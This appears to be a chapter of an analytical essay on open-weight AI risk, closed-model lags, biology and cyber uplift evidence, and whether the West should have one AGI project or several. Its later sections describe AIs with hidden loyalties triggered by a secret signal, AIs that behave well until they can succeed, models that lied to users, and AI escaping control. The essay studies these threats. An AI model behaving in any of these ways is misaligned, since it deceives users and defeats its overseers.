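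Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, expected people to get most of their information through AI before long, and he thought it would be a catastrophe in itself if a few companies controlled those systems. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), by Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer, whose maker cannot guarantee that every use will be safe. Howard therefore wanted governments to regulate uses instead of development. He argued that if governments licensed developers, the licensed companies would still have the full models while everyone else got restricted versions, and he expected people who wanted power to fight for control of the full models.

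Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in October 2023, which LeCun signed. The signatories admitted that open models carry risks, but argued that closed models do too and that public scrutiny tends to make technology safer.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Seger and others, argued for limits on open release. It agreed that openness had served ordinary software well, since a volunteer who finds a bug can usually write a fix that every user installs. But finding a dangerous ability in a model does not show anyone how to remove it, and a malicious user would refuse the fix anyway. The paper accepted open release for most models but preferred gradual release and supervised access for researchers for the most capable ones. Yoshua Bengio, who had long supported open science, made a similar exception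 for very powerful systems. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and its developer cannot recall it.

### Measuring what a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, complained that studies of misuse often showed what an open model could do without checking what people could do already. They proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk:

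1. Specify the threat, including who would attack whom and by what means.
2. Estimate how much of this harm people can already do without open models.
3. List the defences that already limit it.
4. Look for evidence of how much open models add, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on automated searches for software flaws. Attackers and defenders both already had programs for this, and many companies paid outsiders to report bugs. They found little evidence that the open models of the time made matters worse, and defenders could use the models too. They therefore judged the marginal risk low, assuming defenders would keep up. They judged it higher for fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators had made these much easier to produce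 and few defences worked. For several other threats, including biological weapons, they concluded that there was too little research to judge. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used a similar standard when it advised the government to monitor open weights but not yet restrict them.

The method works poorly for a series of releases. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model makes some kind of attack 10 percent likelier than the one before. Each release looks tolerable compared with the last, but after twenty the attack is 1.1<sup>20</sup>, or 6.7, times as likely. Analysts can avoid this by comparing every model with the world before the first release. Timing is a harder problem, because evidence about a model's effects mostly arrives after people have begun to use it, which is too late to reverse the decision. A low marginal risk for the models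 of 2024 is also weak evidence about those of 2028. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that the sixth step exists to expose such assumptions, and that a developer can repeat the exercise before each release, as OpenAI did in part when it imitated attackers before publishing gpt-oss. But this relies heavily on developers' tests of their own models.

### How far behind open models are

The marginal risk of an open model also depends on what closed models already offer. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability, on which the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of task that a model can finish in half of its attempts. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month gap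 means that they can handle tasks 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup>, or 1.74, times as long as open models can.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag behind the first publicly available closed model that matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew daily because no better open model appeared. Release-day figures therefore make open models look closer than they usually are. Those figures have followed no steady trend, and include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

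Estimates also differ because they use different rules for matching models. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. That was above OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. Either model could serve as the match, so the estimated lag could be eight months or five. The index scores are also uncertain. The range for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148 to 159, which included the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

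The choice of tests affects the estimated lag even more. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of tests and estimates a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or by accident, or on similar ones. A model can also be strong overall but weak at a particular task. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model ranked second in the world on one general index before its weights were public. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was well behind the leading American models when British and American government institutes tested its ability to attack software, according to The Decoder.

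All these figures concern closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For the risk of a company seizing power, the gap between its best private model and the best open one matters most, but outsiders cannot measure it.

### Why a closed lead is hard to keep

When a company sells access to its model, rivals can use that access to copy some of the model's abilities. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. The Stanford group built Alpaca this way, using 52,000 examples generated by one of OpenAI's models.

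In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) distilled ChatGPT by training open models on its answers. People often rated the copies about as highly as ChatGPT, but tests showed that the copies had learned its style and little of its knowledge. Distillation became more useful once models began to write out their reasoning. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several small models on 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its R1 model, and they became much better at mathematics. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

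Closed companies can make their models harder to copy by hiding the models' reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Selling nothing would protect them better, but would leave them no income to pay for the next model. A closed lead on a product for sale is therefore likely to last months, not decades. That gives people less reason to fear a permanent monopoly, but also less reason to count on a careful leader having years to spare.

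However, distillation doesn't put the developers who use it in the lead. According to Mozilla, the length of task that open models can finish has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But a developer that learns from a stronger model has less to learn as it gets closer, so open models may not keep improving faster. Distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did much worse at attacking software than at other work, as The Decoder suggests. If closed companies refuse requests for such attacks, their rivals get no answers to train on.

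### Trials with biology novices

Critics of open weights fear biological misuse more than almost any other harm, because a released pathogen can spread on its own. Several groups have studied this risk by comparing people who had a language model with people who had only the internet.

The first trials found that access to a language model made little difference. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of the RAND Corporation had small teams plan imaginary attacks, and expert judges rated the plans made with and without a model about equally feasible. In a study published the same month, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Participants with access to GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

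Later models helped more on written tasks. In a small trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent on a planning exercise, compared with 25 percent for those with only the internet. Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards partly for this reason. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered. The models were closed and had safeguards, yet about 90 percent of the novices reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

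In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do a series of practical laboratory tasks with either language models or only the internet. Four people with language models completed the core series (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent). These numbers are too small to detect anything but a very large effect. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have helped these novices a good deal or slightly hindered them.

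These results suggest that a lack of practical skill was still an obstacle in 2025, and that a lack of knowledge was becoming a much smaller one. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that models now give better written solutions to laboratory problems than people with doctorates do. The next trial might therefore have a different result.

The trials of 2025 and 2026 used closed models. By January 2026, the open model Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's general index than OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025. If Kimi K2.5's knowledge of biology was also comparable, anyone could download roughly the kind of help that those trials measured. The novices' experience suggests that closed models often answer questions like theirs, so the risk added by open models would depend on how well the companies behind closed models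 detect and stop dangerous users.

### Computer attacks

Evidence on computer attacks comes from both real incidents and trials. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that found hundreds of flaws in Firefox and decades-old flaws in other widely used software. Anthropic gave it first to selected organizations so they could repair their systems. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on such risks, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got it.

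That August the Chinese company Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3, at first only to selected security partners (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026), and then published the weights. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's computer security index, against 165 for the Mythos preview and 171 for the best closed models in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the lag at 6 to 7 months but warned that some scores rest on only a few tests. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a lag of 4 to 7 months for earlier open models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

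Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3's weights was a rough test of the warning about Mythos. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, judged that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold as Mythos. A few weeks before the end of October, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had been open, because little had changed in the month since GLM-5.3's release. A flood of newly disclosed flaws followed. In Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous and no longer sure "fine" was the right word.

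On 3 November, British officials were reporting a surge in the discovery of security flaws but no matching rise in their use (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's computer security agency, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that attackers were combining automated hacking software with either cheap open models or access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

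This evidence partly supports each side. The rise began soon after the release of GLM-5.3, as critics would expect, but timing alone doesn't prove a connection, and attackers were also using closed models. A ban on open weights would have left the resellers in business. However, it is at least possible to close the resellers' accounts, whereas nobody can revoke access to a downloaded copy. How much a ban would have helped depends on how many attackers could have switched from open models to closed ones, which the NCSC's finding doesn't establish.

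Lower prices can raise the marginal risk even though attackers were found to have gained no new ability, because attacks that were always possible can become common once they are cheap. AISI ran a long simulated attack that cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which got less far. An attacker who expects to gain $50 would lose money at the first price and make money at the other two, if the cheaper models succeeded as often.

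Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already fixed the flaws, but users had not yet received the fixes. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out this delay. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to lure people to a harmful website, so a working attack program is only one of several things an attack needs to succeed.

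AISI calls the lag between closed and open models a preparation window, in which organizations with access to the strongest closed models can repair their systems before similar open models arrive. Small hospitals and banks may need longer than the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured, as with the switch to new encryption.

### What open models have done for everyone else

Open models were supposed to prevent a few companies from controlling AI, and they have partly done so. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), whose author works for a company that builds open models, three providers still handle about 88 percent of American businesses' working use of AI over the internet. But Mozilla found that open models made up eight of the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models. In Mozilla's survey of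 developers, 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones. Projects with open models were less likely to become working products, mainly because open models were harder to run.

Small groups have also built tools that no large company was likely to offer. Mozilla's examples include speech software for the Māori language and a program that diagnoses disease in cassava plants on a phone without a signal.

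Controlling one's own copy of a model became more valuable in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models because of their hacking abilities. The department soon withdrew the controls, but Lawfare describes a loss of trust among users worldwide that will be hard to repair. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open models so that they could "control their fate." No government can switch off a model that a foreign hospital has already downloaded, which is a check on concentrated power but also makes a dangerous release irreversible.

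Open models have also helped safety research. Researchers outside the big companies can inspect and modify them and repeat one another's experiments, and AISI does some work that requires the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch after removing texts about biological threats from the training data. The models resisted later attempts to teach them this material far better than models with ordinary safeguards did, and lost no measurable ability elsewhere. The protection is incomplete, since a model can still use such information if somebody supplies it. Still, this open research produced one of the few safeguards that might keep working after a model's weights are released.

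Defenders get some of the same benefits. A bank can use an open model to search its own software for flaws without sending the code to another company, and no provider can withdraw the model or mistake the work for an attack. Lambert thinks open models help balance attackers and defenders. That is plausible for well-staffed organizations, but nobody has measured the benefit to defenders as directly as AISI has measured the models' ability to carry out attacks.

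Users of open models still depend on a few suppliers, though the main ones have changed. The timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists eight important releases up to the end of 2024, four of them from Meta. It lists ten from January 2025 to August 2026, of which nine came from China and the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss. Meta offered its Muse Spark model in April 2026 only through its own systems. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the Chinese releases to Huawei's spread of telecoms equipment, with free weights drawing customers towards the paid products around them. If a supplier stops releasing weights, users can keep the models they have, but these will soon be out of date.

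Open weights offer even less protection against a powerful state. Anthropic's main concern is that authoritarian governments will use AI for military superiority or repression, and it argues that whether their models are open is irrelevant to this danger. The most dangerous model might be trained in secret for the Chinese army, which would leave citizens with older models than their government has.

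### Restricting open weights

According to Mozilla, Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules against open models would favour closed ones at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries. Microsoft's open letter of July cited the history of open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. R Street's *Model Panic* objects that restricting one provider may only determine who gets an ability easily and who has to look elsewhere.

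These arguments are strong against a ban by the United States alone, which would have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo but not Moonshot from publishing Kimi. Attackers would have lost only the weaker model. The arguments are much weaker against a ban that China also adopted.

A ban would also be hard to write and enforce. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what one would look like and whether any government could carry it out. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips and large cloud services are likelier chokepoints than files that anyone can copy. American courts might also treat weights as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls this unclear and recommends that any licensing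 system protect speech from the start.

The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some duties unless they pose a systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a little over half the threshold, and that GPT-5 took more than ten times as many. Officials can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but capable open models will continue to fall below it as training becomes more efficient.

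China has more influence over open weights than any other country, and it has not settled on a policy. In July 2026 its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly even by barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank. Nine days after Reuters revealed the meeting, Xi Jinping publicly encouraged openness. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi called for security and control in the same speech, and concludes that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect basic models to remain free, the government to review advanced ones, and the most sensitive to stay within China. In October Beijing announced draft export controls, which CNAS discusses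 in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*

If those controls stopped the release of China's best models, open-weight models would fall further behind without any action by Washington. On Raschka's figures for 3 December, the lag would have been 177 days instead of 93. The best open models therefore depend on a few companies and, increasingly, on one government. Goertzel, Musk and Altman had all wanted openness to free people from this kind of dependence.

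Some proposals fall between a ban and unrestricted release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends releasing models in tiers while developers improve safeguards and society prepares. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) calls for the United States to make safer open models a national priority, so that people have an alternative to Chinese ones. A safer model would help ordinary users, but attackers would have no reason to choose it. Tiered release could do more against attackers, provided that defenders use the extra weeks it gives them and the developer is willing to stop at a tier if evidence of serious risk emerges.

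### How far the record carries over to AGI

Releasing model weights openly has so far caused less harm than its strongest critics feared. No known catastrophe has followed in almost four years, AI gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory in 2025, and attackers have exploited familiar weaknesses. The harm was increasing by late 2026, but open release also has real benefits. On this evidence, a general ban on open weights before 2026 would have been a mistake. Whether a ban would also be a mistake for the strongest models of 2027 depends on evidence about computer attacks that was only beginning to come in.

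The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that open weights are safe. If they had carried a constant 20 percent chance of causing one each year since February 2023, there would have been a 43 percent chance of none by December 2026. The risk was presumably lower at first, because the models of 2023 could do much less.

From 2023 to 2026, closed models reached each level of ability first, so governments, companies and researchers had some months to learn what to expect before anyone could download an equivalent. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an open model is the first to acquire a dangerous ability. If AGI arrives gradually, the delay might protect people in the same way. In a hard takeoff, a lead of 93 days could be long enough for the leading company to become impossible to catch, and open weights would arrive too late to counterbalance its power.

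The same 93-day lead over open models would give a careful developer little time. If the developer in Bostrom's example spent six extra months on safety work, an open model would catch up. Closed rivals are usually closer behind, so they could catch up sooner.

The record provides almost no evidence about loss of control. The open models of these years could not resist correction on a large scale, so their harmlessness in this respect is no evidence about systems that can. The record is only somewhat more informative about biological weapons. In the laboratory trial, most participants failed at the practical work with or without AI. An AGI that could guide every step, or run the equipment itself, would remove that obstacle.

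## One Western AGI project or several

Anyone can download open weights, but very few organizations can train the strongest models. In this section, decentralization refers to how many organizations do that training. Some people want the West to have only one, so that it can work quickly, keep its secrets and avoid a race among Western projects. The alternative is a handful of heavily guarded projects, perhaps two to five, which would also keep their weights secret, and neither side wants to give AGI to everyone.

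### Proposals for a single project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, urged it to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. Under the proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defense secretary would give their supplies a "DX" rating, which gives orders priority over almost all others.

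The commission's program is named after the Manhattan Project, which put the work on the atomic bomb under one military command, but it would pay several competing companies to go faster rather than merge them. It would therefore intensify the race with China without reducing the number of competitors.

Two weeks later, Davidson and Hadshar analysed an actual merger in a research note for Forethought. By centralizing they meant either combining all Western AGI projects or closing all but the leading one, so that a single project does the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Government licensing of large training runs at several companies would not count. They treated "Western" as more or less American, because they expected AGI to arrive too soon for any country except the United States and China to build it.

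Other proposals are international. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that one institution develop advanced AI for its member states, which would ban such work everywhere else. Bengio has suggested that a coalition develop several AGIs in coordination, which would avoid relying on a single system.

When a reader asked why there should not be one global project, Davidson and Hadshar replied that the case for combining American and Chinese projects was probably stronger than the case for combining American ones, since the US government can regulate a race between American companies but not one with China. But they thought the two countries were very unlikely to agree to a joint project. It would also do little for security, because the country most likely to steal the technology would already be a member. Another reader expected spies to pass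 everything learned in the joint project to secret national projects.

Some people support a merger because they think training will become too expensive for more than one project anyway. Davidson and Hadshar answer that rising costs reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. In an invented example where training an AGI costs $100 billion and the market for it is worth $250 billion, two projects could split the market and each make a profit, while three would each lose money. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly, and a government that wants influence over AGI can get it through contracts, as the commission proposed.

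### Racing between Western companies

A single project would have no Western rival to beat, so it would have less reason to skip precautions. In the 2013 race model, going from two teams to one removes all the risk. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger would reduce racing between Western projects, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project might still compete with each other, and regulation could stop separate companies from cutting corners. Rivals may also compete on safety, for example by publishing research that makes them look responsible, or by selling safer products if customers can tell the difference.

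A commenter on their note doubted that customers would reward safety, because a company's environmental and social record has little effect on what people buy. Davidson replied that customers gain nothing personally from a company's good environmental record, but do gain from an AI that serves them faithfully.

The two discussed this again after several companies had released models that blatantly lied to users. Many people, including the commenter, had kept using these models because they were so capable. Davidson agreed that this was evidence against consumer pressure, though he doubted that an ordinary government project would do much better. By then he was also more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six.

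Customers can only punish developers for faults they notice. An AI with dangerous goals might behave well in everyday use and cause trouble only when it had a chance to succeed.

### Racing with China

Davidson and Hadshar argue that the United States would have less need to race if its lead over China were larger. It could then slow down at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence, without being overtaken. Pooling the American companies' computers should increase the lead. Suppose three equal companies, each tripling its computing power every year, merge. The merged project would immediately have the computing power that each company would otherwise have reached a year later.

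The project could lose this advantage. If bureaucracy and a lack of competing ideas made it 20 percent slower than the separate companies, its one-year gain would disappear after five years, or after two years if it were 50 percent slower. (These numbers are invented and leave out every source of progress except computing power.) China might also merge its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If the merger was meant to beat China, American politicians might find it hard to pause at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead.

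Readers of the note disagreed about whether centralized research is slow. One argued that the Manhattan Project was poor evidence that centralized research is fast, because hardly anyone in the West had funded work on a bomb before then. This reader also blamed centralization for the slow progress of nuclear fusion. In the 1960s many groups were trying different designs, but supporters of one large and expensive type of reactor then won most of the government money. Another reader thought fusion was too hard before modern magnets and materials existed, so the difficulty may have caused the centralization.

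Slower progress could also be an argument for a merger. Safety researchers would have more time, and a single project that found a warning sign could stop and study it without asking any Western rival to do the same. Davidson and Hadshar called this position reasonable, but preferred delays used for safety work to delays caused by incompetence.

They were unsure whether a merger would increase or reduce racing with China, but guessed that it would increase it. The effect depends partly on how large each government believes the lead is, because a government that underestimates its lead will race when it does not need to. By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open model was only about three months behind in December 2026, so the United States would need a larger lead to pause for long, whether or not its companies had merged.

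### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, opposes an American Manhattan Project for AGI because the project would give rival states a reason to sabotage it. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would have to fear that the rival would either dominate it or lose control of the AI. Before the rival finished, the threatened state could corrupt the training, hack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

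Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They doubt that anyone could hide a giant project, so they think an attempt to monopolize superintelligence would probably provoke sabotage. They want the great powers to make the threat of sabotage clear enough that nobody tries. They also want states to cooperate on nonproliferation by tracking advanced chips much as they track nuclear weapons material, and by protecting model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors.

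Their strategy differs from both sides of the dispute over a merger. Like Davidson and Hadshar, they expect a national sprint to provoke China. But they focus more on keeping dangerous AI from terrorists than on what its legitimate owners might do with it. They would have governments tightly control chips and weights regardless of how many companies there were.

Deterrence requires each state to see when the other has gone too far, and this may be harder with AI than with missiles. A company can improve its algorithms on computers it already owns, which leaves little for satellites to detect. A rival might notice too late, or attack a harmless project by mistake. Several projects would also be harder to sabotage than one, since the others could continue after an attack. That resilience would help the United States keep its lead but weaken the deterrent. The threat of Chinese sabotage also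 would not stop an American president or chief executive from using AI to seize power at home.

### Security against theft

A thief who copies a model's weights gets its abilities without paying for the training. A single project would have fewer security systems to fail, more money to spend on each, and probably the government's best protection. However, it would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack sooner and try harder. It could also have more employees for spies to bribe or deceive. Davidson and Hadshar compare three companies of 100 employees each with a merged project of 1,000.

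A commenter thought that several projects would still be much easier to steal from. Suppose a thief has a 50 percent chance of success against the merged project. Against three separate projects, the thief has to divide the effort, so the chance of success against each falls to 33 percent. The chance of stealing from at least one is then 1 − 0.67<sup>3</sup>, or 70 percent. Three projects would be as safe as one only if the chance for each fell to about 21 percent.

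This calculation assumes that the three break-ins are independent. If the companies bought the same faulty equipment, a thief who could rob one could probably rob all three, so the chance of at least one theft would be closer to 33 percent. The calculation also assumes that a theft from any of the three would be as harmful as a theft from the merged project, which is true only if the companies are about equally advanced.

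Davidson and Hadshar replied that each project only needs to be secure enough, even if a single one would be more secure. They expected that the US government could bring two to five projects up to SL4, and perhaps SL5, the top two levels on a security scale from the RAND Corporation. SL5 aims to withstand the most determined attacks by the most capable states. If each project had a 2 percent risk of having its model stolen, having three projects would raise the total risk to just under 6 percent. Some people would accept that increase in order to have rival projects, but it would be too high for anyone who thinks one stolen model could kill millions.

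Another commenter objected that the note compares projects at the same date instead of at the same level of ability. The commenter argued that a given model is worth the same to a thief whoever trained it, so better protection should mean fewer thefts. Davidson and Hadshar answered that a merger would give China a stronger motive to steal. If the United States put everything into a single AGI project, China might conclude that AGI mattered more than anything else and that the United States meant to dominate the world. They thought a merger for the sake of safety might alarm China less, but that competition with China was a much more likely reason to merge.

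They concluded that a merger would make theft harder but also give rivals a stronger motive to steal, so the overall effect was unclear. They thought a merger was more likely to stop criminals and weaker states than to stop China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive. Even perfect protection of the weights would not stop rivals from distilling a commercially available model.

### How a merger would concentrate power

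This factor decided Davidson and Hadshar against a merger. A single project would control the resources now divided among several rivals. No other Western developer would have both the expertise to detect its misconduct and a reason to expose it.

Outsiders would probably also have worse AI. Competing companies sell their new models quickly because customers would otherwise go elsewhere. A monopoly could charge high prices for an older model and keep the newest for its own research and planning. One commenter thought people could easily wait a few more years for the benefits of AI. Davidson and Hadshar replied that they were worried less about the wait than about the imbalance between people with advanced AI and people without it, which could have permanent effects even if brief.

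A single project would also be closer to the government, because the president can pay much more attention to one project than to five. The project would gain access to state resources, the president would gain influence over it, and each would be less able to restrain the other.

A well-designed project could reduce these dangers. The law could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, require it to report what its AI can do, and forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Davidson and Hadshar considered such rules less reliable than competition, because a government can change a rule, whereas a company that ignores its competitors loses business. They had seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from disregarding the checks on it. They concluded that a merger would concentrate power, perhaps only a little or perhaps enormously, depending on the project's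 design and on how concentrated the industry would become anyway.

They also mention an exception, but give it little weight. Separate companies might put the United States so far ahead that it could dominate the world. If a merger slowed American work enough for China to keep up, power would be less concentrated globally, though more concentrated within the United States.

### Three ways to seize power with AI

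In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They describe three dangers: AI that replaces the people whose cooperation a ruler needs, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

Someone who seizes power usually needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep working. In August 1991, opponents of reform tried to take control in Moscow and failed, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If robots and AI systems personally loyal to a leader did the work of soldiers and officials, that leader would not need anyone else's consent. The leader might not have to replace the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces did not intervene.

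Buying military AI from several suppliers would reduce the risk of a coup if a plotter needed to control all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three suppliers has an independent 5 percent chance of being controlled by a plotter. The chance that all three are controlled is about 1 in 8,000, and the chance that at least two are is 0.7 percent. But if controlling one supplier's systems is enough for a coup, the risk is 14 percent, nearly three times as high as with a single supplier. Several suppliers are therefore safer only if one supplier's systems can resist another's, or if no supplier provides enough of the army's systems to carry out a coup alone.

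Rival suppliers offer much less protection against a head of state who openly orders all of them to deliver AI that obeys no one else. Each company might comply for fear that a competitor would take the contract. The remedy in this case is a rule that military AI must obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and courts and legislators willing to enforce it.

An AI has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its users or the public but has been trained to favour someone else. It might give subtly biased advice for years, or behave normally until it received a hidden signal. A few people at the developer could arrange this. Once AI systems do most of the work of designing new ones, a secretly loyal AI could build the same loyalty into its successors. The army and the civil service might then buy those successors without suspecting anything.

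Several projects would give a country more people with the skill to find a hidden loyalty in an AI, and one company's AIs could examine another's. A company would also have a strong commercial reason to expose a rival. However, competitors usually see only a model's answers, and ordinary questions are unlikely to include the signal that activates the loyalty. Fierce competition can even make the problem worse because, as Davidson and Hadshar note, it gives a chief executive an excuse to skip checks.

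Exclusive access would help a plotter even if the AI was openly loyal to its developer. The head of a project might have the equivalent of thousands of brilliant strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while the police, courts and rival politicians had only ordinary advisers or weaker AI. If there were several projects of similar strength, the plotter's opponents could get comparable help from another company.

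That protection depends on how far ahead the leader is and whether the others sell their best models. A commenter described a case in which none would. Suppose it costs $10 million to start selling access to a model. One seller could earn $100 million, but two would undercut each other until neither recovered the $10 million. Each company might then keep its model private. The commenter came to think this unlikely, and Davidson and Hadshar doubted it because any of the companies could start selling anyway and all would eventually need income. A delay of some months between building a model and selling it is more realistic, but even that could be dangerous in a hard takeoff.

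Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring the leading project to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, and to sell other AGI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). If the leader's effective computing power grew tenfold each year, its rivals would be at most a year behind. If AI sped up research so much that tenfold growth took only a month, they would be a month behind, but the difference in ability could be just as large. Selling weights would also give thieves more places to steal a strong model from.

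### Whether more projects mean more gambles

Davidson and Hadshar stress that it is very unclear whether merging would be good or bad. They tentatively think it would probably be bad, because it would concentrate power without greatly reducing the other risks. They also put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, which is lower than many safety researchers' estimates. A commenter pointed out that their view depends heavily on this estimate, because people can use AGI to seize power only if it obeys them. Someone who expects AGI to escape control should therefore care most about how careful the first project to build it is.

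The commenter who objected in the most detail applied Bostrom's urn to AGI. Each project that builds AGI draws a ball from the urn, and some of the balls are AIs with dangerous goals. The commenter believed that an AI trying to destroy or subdue humanity would defeat an equally strong AI trying to protect it, because people die easily, fear for their families and give in to threats. Building a safe AGI three months before somebody else built a dangerous one would therefore help very little. If each project has an independent 5 percent chance of disaster, five projects have a 23 percent chance of at least one. Even projects that did not race would add to this risk, so regulation against racing would not remove it.

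Davidson replied that one good project could also make the others safer. It might discover how to make AI safe and share the method, or make every developer more careful by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to AIs that seek power. It might also show that a company can work safely and still make money, which would remove the others' excuse for not doing so. He would rather have five projects, two of which had worked out how to make AI safe, than a single project with a two in five chance of working it out.

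The commenter thought a shared method would be valuable but did not expect companies to give away secrets worth so much. They also thought evidence of danger would help mainly by persuading a government to stop everyone, which they regarded as a form of centralization.

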